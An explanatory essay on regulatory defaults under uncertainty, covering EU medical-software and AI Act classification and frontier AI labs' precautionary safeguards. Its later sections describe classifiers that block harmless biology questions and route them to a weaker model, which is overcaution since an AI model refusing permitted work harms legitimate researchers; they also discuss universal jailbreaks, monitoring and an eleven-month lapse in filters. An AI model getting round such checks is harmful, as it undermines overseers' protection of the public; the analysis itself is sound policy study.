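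The extensions prevented shortages, but they gave older products an advantage. The maker of an old diagnostic app could keep selling it based on its own declaration, while a competitor with a new and possibly better app had to wait for a certificate. The older app also lost its extension if its maker significantly changed its design or purpose, so companies had a reason to put off improvements beyond minor corrections.

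Some protections could apply without delay because they needed no assessor. From May 2021, makers of these older products had to follow the new rules on monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents.

### The proposal to revise the rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, writes that an evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the proposed change to Rule 11 was meant to match software's class more closely to clinical risk and avoid up-classification.

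Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's 2025 proposal would put more medical software in the lower risk classes. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects those classes to widen, so that some software would no longer need a notified body. In *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, Solicitors Journal expects almost all medical software to remain in at least Class IIa, even when used in non-serious situations. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT, considers several key terms too open to interpretation. If specialists cannot tell which class the new text implies, small manufacturers will probably struggle too.

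The proposal would also let notified bodies issue certificates without an expiry date, according to Gleiss Lutz. Certificates currently last at most five years. The bodies had issued about 9,700 first-time certificates by February 2026, and renewing all of them every five years would mean roughly 1,900 renewals a year, about a third of the number of certificates added in the previous 12 months. Ending renewals would therefore free a good deal of capacity, though the bodies would still carry out periodic reviews.

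The current rules remain in force. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) said negotiations between Parliament, the member states and the Commission were expected to begin around the end of the year at the earliest.

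Groups reacted to the committee's vote in line with their interests. The German industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed the changes to the classification rules in *MDR-Reform* and estimated that the reform could save €3.3 billion a year. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. In its July statement, *Medizinprodukte*, it had already accused the Commission of giving up the precautionary principle and objected to the near-abolition of unannounced audits. Inspection companies earn money from assessments, but they also see the files that manufacturers submit.

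### The case for a higher class

Manufacturers have sold dangerous products after too little scrutiny. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip joint, entered the American market through a 510(k) notification, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related product in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two devices worldwide. Around one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

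Software can do similar harm. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Its software reused code from an earlier model, in which separate hardware safeguards had hidden at least one of the errors. An assessor who looked only at the code's good record would have missed the danger, because the new machine relied on the code far more than the old one did.

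A higher class does not help much if the assessment is poor. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years before regulators stopped it in 2010. The scandal helped prompt the EU's current regulation, but the implants were already in the highest class and a notified body had certified the manufacturer. PIP hid the silicone from inspectors, whose visits were announced, which makes the TÜV-Verband's defence of unannounced audits persuasive.

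These cases justify outside checks for products that can seriously injure people. They are weaker support for requiring a notified body to assess nearly all medical software, since most of it cannot do comparable damage. The high number of incomplete submissions may mean that manufacturers left to assess themselves would overlook real safety problems, or that the paperwork is too complicated.

### Precedents and queues

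In the earlier break-even calculation, a month in the strict status counts as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of 20. The American exit took IDx-DR about three months, and with a wait of that length, strict treatment is worthwhile if the product has more than a 13% chance of being dangerous. With the 15-month wait typical of Europe's notified bodies, the chance has to be above 43%.

De Novo decisions also reduce the work of reviewing later products. Suppose an AI regulator receives 100 systems of ten types. A full review takes 30 working days, and comparing a system with an earlier decision takes five. If the regulator fully reviews one system of each type and compares the other 90 with those ten, the work takes 750 days instead of 3,000. If all 100 systems are of different types, precedents save no time.

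In Europe, by contrast, each certificate covers a single manufacturer's products, so a competitor with nearly identical software needs its own assessment, although Rule 11 makes its likely class clear in advance. The work for notified bodies therefore grows with the number of products, and the EU can keep up only by authorising more bodies or requiring less of each assessment.

However, one wrong precedent can misclassify many systems. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly putting a dangerous system in a low class, and it receives ten equally dangerous systems of the same type. If it reviews each one independently, it will misclassify one on average and almost never all ten. If the first decision governs the other nine, it will still misclassify one on average, but it will have a 10% chance of misclassifying all ten. The regulator should therefore spend more time on the first review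 of a new type than on any later one, and it needs the power to reopen that review and reclassify every system that relied on it.

Small differences between each product and the one before can also add up over a long chain of comparisons, until the last product has little in common with the first. An AI regulator could limit this by comparing every new system with the one it first reviewed in full, and by publishing how much the model, the users or the purpose may change before a new review is necessary. This would work for software that ranks job applicants, because the products do much the same thing and a regulator can test them the same way. But a general assistant has so many uses that a decision about one customer's system may be little help with the next.

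## The EU AI Act: classifying systems whose purpose is unclear

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk only if it fits a description that lawmakers have already written, so a use that nobody foresaw carries no high-risk duties until someone amends the law. American law, by contrast, puts a medical device in the strictest class because it is new. General assistants are hard to classify under the EU Act because whether they fit a description depends largely on what their makers say they are for.

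### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. Medical software that a notified body must assess under Rule 11 is one example. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes a less obvious case, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it may count as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

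*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this route. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer count as safety components. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, so the gas software probably stays in the class. The amendment also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

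Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that the list is exhaustive. Only a formal amendment can add to it, though the Commission has to review it every year. Until a dangerous use is added, systems with that use stay outside the high-risk class, and an authority that wanted to stop one would have to rely on its general powers over dangerous products.

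The provider classifies its own system before selling it, and an authority may check the classification later. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council, only biometric systems on the list currently involve an outside assessment body, called a notified body. If hiring software is wrongly classified as high-risk, its maker therefore has to pay for testing and paperwork but doesn't face the 15-month wait typical for medical certificates. A cautious default is thus less burdensome than it is for medical devices. But because the maker checks its own compliance, the high-risk label gives job applicants less assurance than a notified body's certificate gives patients.

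### The four exemption conditions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets at least one of four conditions. These conditions are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The 2026 amendment did not change them. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Cannot be exempt on this ground |
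|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the person deciding |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
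| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission states that, beyond these conditions, there is no separate assessment of whether a system's risk is significant. A system that meets one of them can therefore be exempt even if some risk remains, while one that meets none is still classified as high-risk even if its provider has excellent evidence that it is harmless. Rule 11 has the same drawback for medical software.

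A small difference in design can change how a system is classified, even if the output is the same. The Commission would exempt a program that writes job descriptions from a list of tasks and qualifications a recruiter has supplied. If the program works out the necessary qualifications itself, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

Having a human approve each result does not exempt a system. The human's role matters only as evidence of what the system does, for example that it merely refines a decision someone has already made.

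A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions might qualify for the exemption as a pattern detector, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs tool that estimates the risk of a shipment from its route and container number does not profile anyone. The bar on profiling probably keeps more systems in the high-risk class than the wording of the four conditions does, since most software that scores or ranks people evaluates their personal characteristics.

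### Claiming the exemption

The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system. The document must describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls under a listed use, name the condition it meets and explain why it does not profile people. An authority can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database, and the European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before buying.

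In 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. They deleted the list of member states where the system is on sale and the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. The entry still names the exemption condition, so a reader can learn that a provider claims its system performs a "preparatory task" but not why. The lawmakers argued that a shorter entry is more proportionate and that authorities can still request the full assessment. But the deleted summaries would have helped authorities decide which assessments to request.

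If an authority finds that an exempted system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around them. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

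The fine may not deter the smallest providers at all. A firm with a turnover of €5 million faces a fine of at most €150,000. If complying with the high-risk requirements would cost €200,000, then counting only the fine, falsely claiming an exemption is cheaper even if the authority is certain to discover it. The order to comply is the more serious threat, because the firm would have to pay for compliance anyway or withdraw its product.

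### Systems offered for every purpose

In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission presumes, as described in the first section, that a system marketed for general use is also meant for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Almost any modern chatbot can compare a CV with a job advertisement, so a provider would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

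The legal basis for the presumption is open to dispute. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the definition of "intended purpose" did not change. It is still the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for some uses that do not fit the intended purpose. A provider could argue that hiring was a foreseeable use of its assistant but never an intended one, and that non-binding guidelines cannot make a foreseeable use an intended one.

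The Commission's answer is good when the provider describes its system broadly. A firm that advertises "one assistant for every team" has described a purpose that includes use by the personnel department. The answer is weaker when a provider releases a capable system with a short manual and makes no claims about who should use it. Freshfields seems to read the paragraph cautiously, writing that the purpose of such systems "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, where the Commission wrote "will be deemed".

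The draft also prevents providers from avoiding the high-risk class by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission treats several AI systems, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A program that converts CVs into a standard format can be exempt when a firm uses it by itself, but not when it is the first stage of a system that scores applicants. A separate program that books interviews after recruiters have chosen whom to invite could remain exempt.

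### Whether doubt means high-risk

The European Commission's draft suggests that a provider in doubt about a system's classification put its questions to the AI Act service desk or to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not specify the system's status while the provider waits for an answer. The draft contains no rule that a system counts as high-risk when in doubt, either in its general principles or in its guidance on the exemption or on recruitment.

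The European Commission resolves some kinds of doubt against the provider. It wants authorities to interpret the conditions in Article 6(3) narrowly, because the article is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must be able to demonstrate that its system meets one of these conditions, so a tool stays in the high-risk class if nobody can tell whether its task is really preparatory. No equivalent rule covers doubt about whether a system's use is on the high-risk list at all, although the Commission reads some entries broadly, including "to evaluate candidates".

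| What is uncertain | Status in the meantime | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system with a listed use meets an exemption condition | High-risk | The provider shows that it meets one |
| Whether a broadly marketed system is meant for a listed use | High-risk, under the draft guidelines | The provider excludes the use in all its materials |
| Whether a known use falls under an entry on the list | Whatever the provider concludes | An authority or a court disagrees |
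| Whether a new, unlisted use is dangerous | Not high-risk | The Commission adds it to the list |

The strict defaults apply where the provider can resolve the doubt itself, by documenting the system's task or describing its purpose properly. This is sensible, since the provider has the information and can supply it with fairly little effort. The last row is harder to defend, because the provider of a new kind of system may know more about its dangers than anyone else, but the classification rules give it no reason to share what it knows.

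### The hiring assistant

In the first section's example, an employer asks a general assistant for the five best applicants. The European Commission gives a "top 5 candidates" list as an example of a high-risk output. None of the exemption's four conditions applies, because the assistant makes a value judgement about each applicant and recommends whom to consider. Even if one did apply, the employer could not use the exemption, because the assistant evaluates applicants' suitability from their personal data, which is profiling.

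The same assistant can do other work in the same department without being high-risk. If it only extracts information from CVs and files it in a database that recruiters can search, the Commission would exempt it. If an applicant at home asks the assistant how to adapt her CV to the vacancy, that use is not on the list, because it happens outside the employer's control. The software still compares a CV with a job description, as it does in the ranking. Its class depends on who is using it and what for, so testing the software would not reveal its class.

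If the original provider consistently excluded hiring, the employer takes over the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help the new one, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

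A careful provider therefore has reason to exclude hiring explicitly, since this avoids both the high-risk class and the duty to help. The employer must then document a system that it did not build and may be unable to inspect. Realistically, it would have to stop using the system to rank applicants or buy a product made for recruitment. Either would probably be better for applicants, provided the employer notices what its recruiters are doing.

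It is uncertain whether a few recruiters pasting CVs into a chatbot legally changes its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer takes on a provider's duties.

Two bodies may have to settle the matter. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole authority over the provider if it made both the assistant and the underlying model. A national authority still supervises the employer. If that authority suspects that the problem is the provider's vague marketing, it has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

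### How much is still unclear

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from companies under the Act as then drafted. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, and a default for unclear cases would have determined the status of 40% of the systems.

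That figure is now mainly of historical interest. The sample was not random, and the final Act contains exemption conditions that the original proposal lacked. The Commission's examples have since settled many ordinary cases, such as programs that schedule interviews or check professional licences. But the Commission needed nearly 150 pages to explain Annex III alone, so a small firm without a lawyer may still find it hard to classify its product.

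The guidance has also been late. The Commission was due to publish it by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the draft appeared on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the date for adopting the final version, so providers are still planning from the draft. Paragraph 12 in particular could change before then.

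Most of the technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements do not exist yet, which is a further problem for providers that accept the label. A system that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing or documentation, which raises the cost of high-risk classification.

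There were also delays in setting up national authorities, which the European Parliament and Council cite as one reason for amending the Act. They also require the Commission to give the AI Office enough staff with the right technical expertise, but they set no number and leave funding to the normal budget procedure. Because the Act lets providers classify their own systems, it relies heavily on later checks. In a country whose authority is not yet working, a provider that is unsure how to classify its system may have nobody to ask except the service desk, and an overconfident provider runs little risk of being challenged.

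### The default until the rules apply

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the classification rules as well as the duties, so a provider does not yet have to document or justify an exemption under Article 6.

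The default in the meantime is therefore light, whatever the draft guidelines suggest. An employer can use AI to rank applicants today without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties. Data protection and equality law still protect applicants, and the Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

For some products this default will last well beyond 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a provider that lawfully sells a single copy before that date can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The postponement gives providers another 16 months to qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for use by public authorities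 must still comply by 2 August 2030.

A provider of hiring software therefore has good reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant changes afterwards, much as makers of older medical software had reason to put off improvements. The effect may be smaller for AI, because a product that never changes quickly falls behind its competitors, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Still, a job applicant in 2029 may have fewer protections simply because the employer bought software launched before December 2027.

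The case for postponement is that the duties would have been expensive and unevenly enforced without standards or working authorities. That is a fair argument for delaying the requirements on testing and technical documentation. But the postponement also covers simple duties, such as telling applicants that an AI system is involved in decisions about them. The argument is less convincing for these because they need neither a standard nor a reviewer.

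### A presumption based on computing power

The Act uses a firmer default for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will.

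To rebut the presumption under Article 52, the provider must present well-supported arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its status. The 2026 amendment did not change either article. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a provider had succeeded, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of models for which the presumption was rebutted.

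A provider would have the best chance of rebutting the presumption if a large training run went badly and produced a weak model. It would have to prove to the Commission that its expensive model falls well short of its rivals, which few companies would want to do shortly before trying to sell it. Providers may therefore leave the presumption unchallenged even where it is wrong.

Computing power works as a trigger because the provider can estimate it before release and cannot alter it by changing the product's description. A provider can, however, escape paragraph 12 by changing that description. This is partly the aim, since the new description tells customers what the system is not for. But the software can stay the same, and customers may keep using it as before.

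The threshold can still misclassify models, because developers can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations as training methods improve. The Commission can respond by designating a model below the threshold or by changing the threshold. The number of operations also doesn't indicate whether anyone will use the model to choose job applicants, so it cannot replace the rules based on a system's purpose.

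### Objections to the categories and the exemption

One objection is that the high-risk categories are too broad. The European Commission gives the example of a website that helps consumers find self-employed people for various tasks. If the site uses AI to rank these workers, it is high-risk because the ranking affects their income. The Act defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, but the owner cannot get the site out of the high-risk class by showing that both are low. For a small site where each worker finds one job a year, the cost of complying could easily outweigh the unfairness prevented.

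Defenders of the categories can reply that a list of uses is quicker to apply than an estimate of risk, and that providers who estimated their own risk would tend to rate it low. The high-risk label is also not a ban. These arguments work well for software that large employers use to filter thousands of applicants, but they do not help the small website much. An exemption for systems that affect few people, or have only slight effects, would fit such cases better. The Commission can add conditions to Article 6(3), so the exemption would not need a new law.

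The opposite objection is that the exemption is too easy to abuse, because the company that decides whether a system qualifies also saves money if it does. The main safeguards are the narrow reading of the conditions, the bar on exempting systems that profile people, the public register and the threat of a fine. They are reasonably strong against a provider that claims an exemption for a tool that ranks people, since the purpose stated in the register could reveal the ranking.

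The Act's safeguards are much weaker against a provider that claims its system has no listed use at all. Such a provider does not need to register the system or write an assessment. To use the exemption, it would have to state in writing that the system does fall under a listed use, and that admission would be awkward if an authority later rejected the exemption. A firm with a borderline product may therefore prefer to argue that the list never covered it. An authority can check a sample of the registered exemptions, but it has no list of the systems that providers left out. Requiring a short entry for every AI system sold for use in the eight areas would create a list to sample from. Providers of general assistants could still claim not to sell into any particular area, so the requirement would need to include them by name.

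## Frontier models: stronger safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

The EU presumes that AI models above its computing threshold pose a risk. Companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have also set defaults for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities, and in 2025 each applied those safeguards to a model without knowing whether it had those abilities.

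### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for models that reach them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying them. Such a model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which should withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Earlier Claude models had only ASL-2 protections, meaning that Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests and guarded them against opportunistic theft.

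The policy also required Anthropic to apply the higher standard if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A model with inconclusive test results therefore needed the stronger protections. Ambulance crews follow a similar rule when they take a patient to a trauma centre because they are unsure how serious the injuries are. Doctors there can usually find out the same day, whereas Anthropic was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025.

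Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, although it did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Opus 4 was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at tasks about acquiring viruses, and it used tools more skillfully. It also behaved more worryingly when experts probed it for dangerous help, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved only modestly, and Anthropic did not think it was near the threshold. The default therefore applied to only one of the two new models, so being new was not enough to trigger it.

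None of these results showed that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Testing this directly would be unethical, so testers measure performance on substitute tasks and have to guess what score would amount to real help. After the release, Ho and Berg (2025) examined this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic wrote that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it.

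An easy test on which every new model gets top marks cannot show that any of them is safe. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains came mostly in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted to be ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use. Those are good reasons, but because Anthropic already wanted to apply the protections, the episode is weaker evidence that a reluctant company would follow a rule requiring them when danger can't be ruled out.

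### What the protections covered

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help someone make a weapon, and generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

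The safeguards also had a narrow aim. Making such a weapon takes a long time and many steps, so Anthropic focused on blocking extended help rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all of a system's safeguards.

Other measures were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Slower monitoring systems examined conversations afterwards, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to reinforce the classifiers within days or weeks of a jailbreak being discovered. Organisations it vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking but would still be monitored.

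ASL-3 also protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights are a very large file, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice the theft.

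All of these protections could start on the day of release, because none depended on finishing the evaluation or finding an outside assessor. Opus 4 went on sale with its interim duties already in force, whereas a medical device stays off the market while it waits for a European certificate.

### OpenAI's "High" designations

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is rated "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The agent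 refuses prompts that could be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems flag suspicious requests for expert review.

OpenAI described its caution as a choice, while Anthropic's policy required caution in cases of doubt. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since Anthropic also explained its decision by saying that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the difference matters for later models, because a company that has chosen to be cautious can choose otherwise next time without breaking any rule.

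The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the designation. NTI's *Risky Business* lists classifying a system as High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review, faults OpenAI for not saying whether it had put the High level's security controls in place. It also calls the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that the controls were in place. This is a serious weakness, because a precautionary label protects people only through the safeguards that come with it.

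OpenAI later extended the High level to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, building on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. The card's introduction does not repeat the sentence about lacking definitive evidence, so it does not show how much the designation rested on precaution and how much on test results.

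### Whether anyone has used the exit

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded the model had not passed the threshold. Neither company appears to have reversed a precautionary designation since then, and both have applied the same kind of safeguards to later models.

| Model | Area | What the company said about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It had not determined whether the model needed the protections |
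| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | It had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition |
| GPT-5's reasoning version, August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | The same wording as for ChatGPT agent |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Biology | Its tests showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant help |

OpenAI made the comparison with ChatGPT agent when it released GPT-5. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which describes the help as capabilities that such a person could not find anywhere else. Anthropic had been unsure about Opus 4, but about a year later it found that a much stronger model could provide this help. The early precaution looks sensible because Anthropic had a year of practice with its filters by then, though the later finding does not show that Opus 4 itself crossed the risk threshold.

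Ruling out danger from a model is difficult, even for a company that wants to do it. As with miss rates, a small sample is weak evidence. If 16 novices tried a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, which would be alarming if thousands of people might try. By the time a larger trial ended, the company would probably be selling a newer model and would gain little from ruling out danger from the old one.

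Anthropic has still relaxed some restrictions without having to show that a model was harmless. It has made its filters more precise, approved particular users and reworded a threshold.

### The policy change of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its scaling policy. It expects to issue these reports every three to six months. They go further than the system cards that accompany each model, and outsiders have learned a good deal from them, including some embarrassing facts about the company's mistakes.

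Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, criticised the new version for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length that the change was necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the company could neither rule out a danger nor guard against it, it had to hold the model back. If Calvin's reading is right, the company could now report the problem and carry on. Amodei's defence has some force, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a rule for uncertain cases loses much of its value if it no longer applies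 when following it would require the greatest sacrifice.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for general release with any existing safeguards. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

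Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model in two forms. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, is limited to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. When a filter stops a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Version 5.2 of both models, released on 9 November 2026, keeps the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes.

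Tiered access lifts restrictions based on evidence about the user rather than the model. A laboratory can gain access by proving that it is genuine and has a legitimate purpose, which Anthropic can check from documents and past conduct, without having to prove that the model is harmless, which may be impossible. The safety of the most dangerous capabilities then depends on how reliable the vetting is.

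Anthropic's use of contractors shows how vetting can fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so finding a suspicious exchange required going back to the raw transcripts.

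The gap therefore opened with the first ASL-3 release and lasted eleven months. When Anthropic discovered it, the company had another Claude model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the past, although an automated search can miss things. More importantly, Anthropic concluded that other such gaps had become more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

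### What the filters cost

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and it admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. This average understates the effect on people who work in biology, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions concerned biology and the filter stopped all of them, every biologist would lose the model's full abilities, but the average would rise by only 2 percentage points.

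Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model when asked to explain what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the filters. Programmers and accountants therefore got the model sooner, but biologists had some harmless questions sent to a weaker model.

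In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. But it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure does not measure how many of the remaining blocks affect legitimate work. That share may be high for professionals, because the classifier blocks any request that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

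Some legitimate biology research involves dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that sees only the request may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. More training would not fix this limitation, which is the best argument for verifying users. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters.

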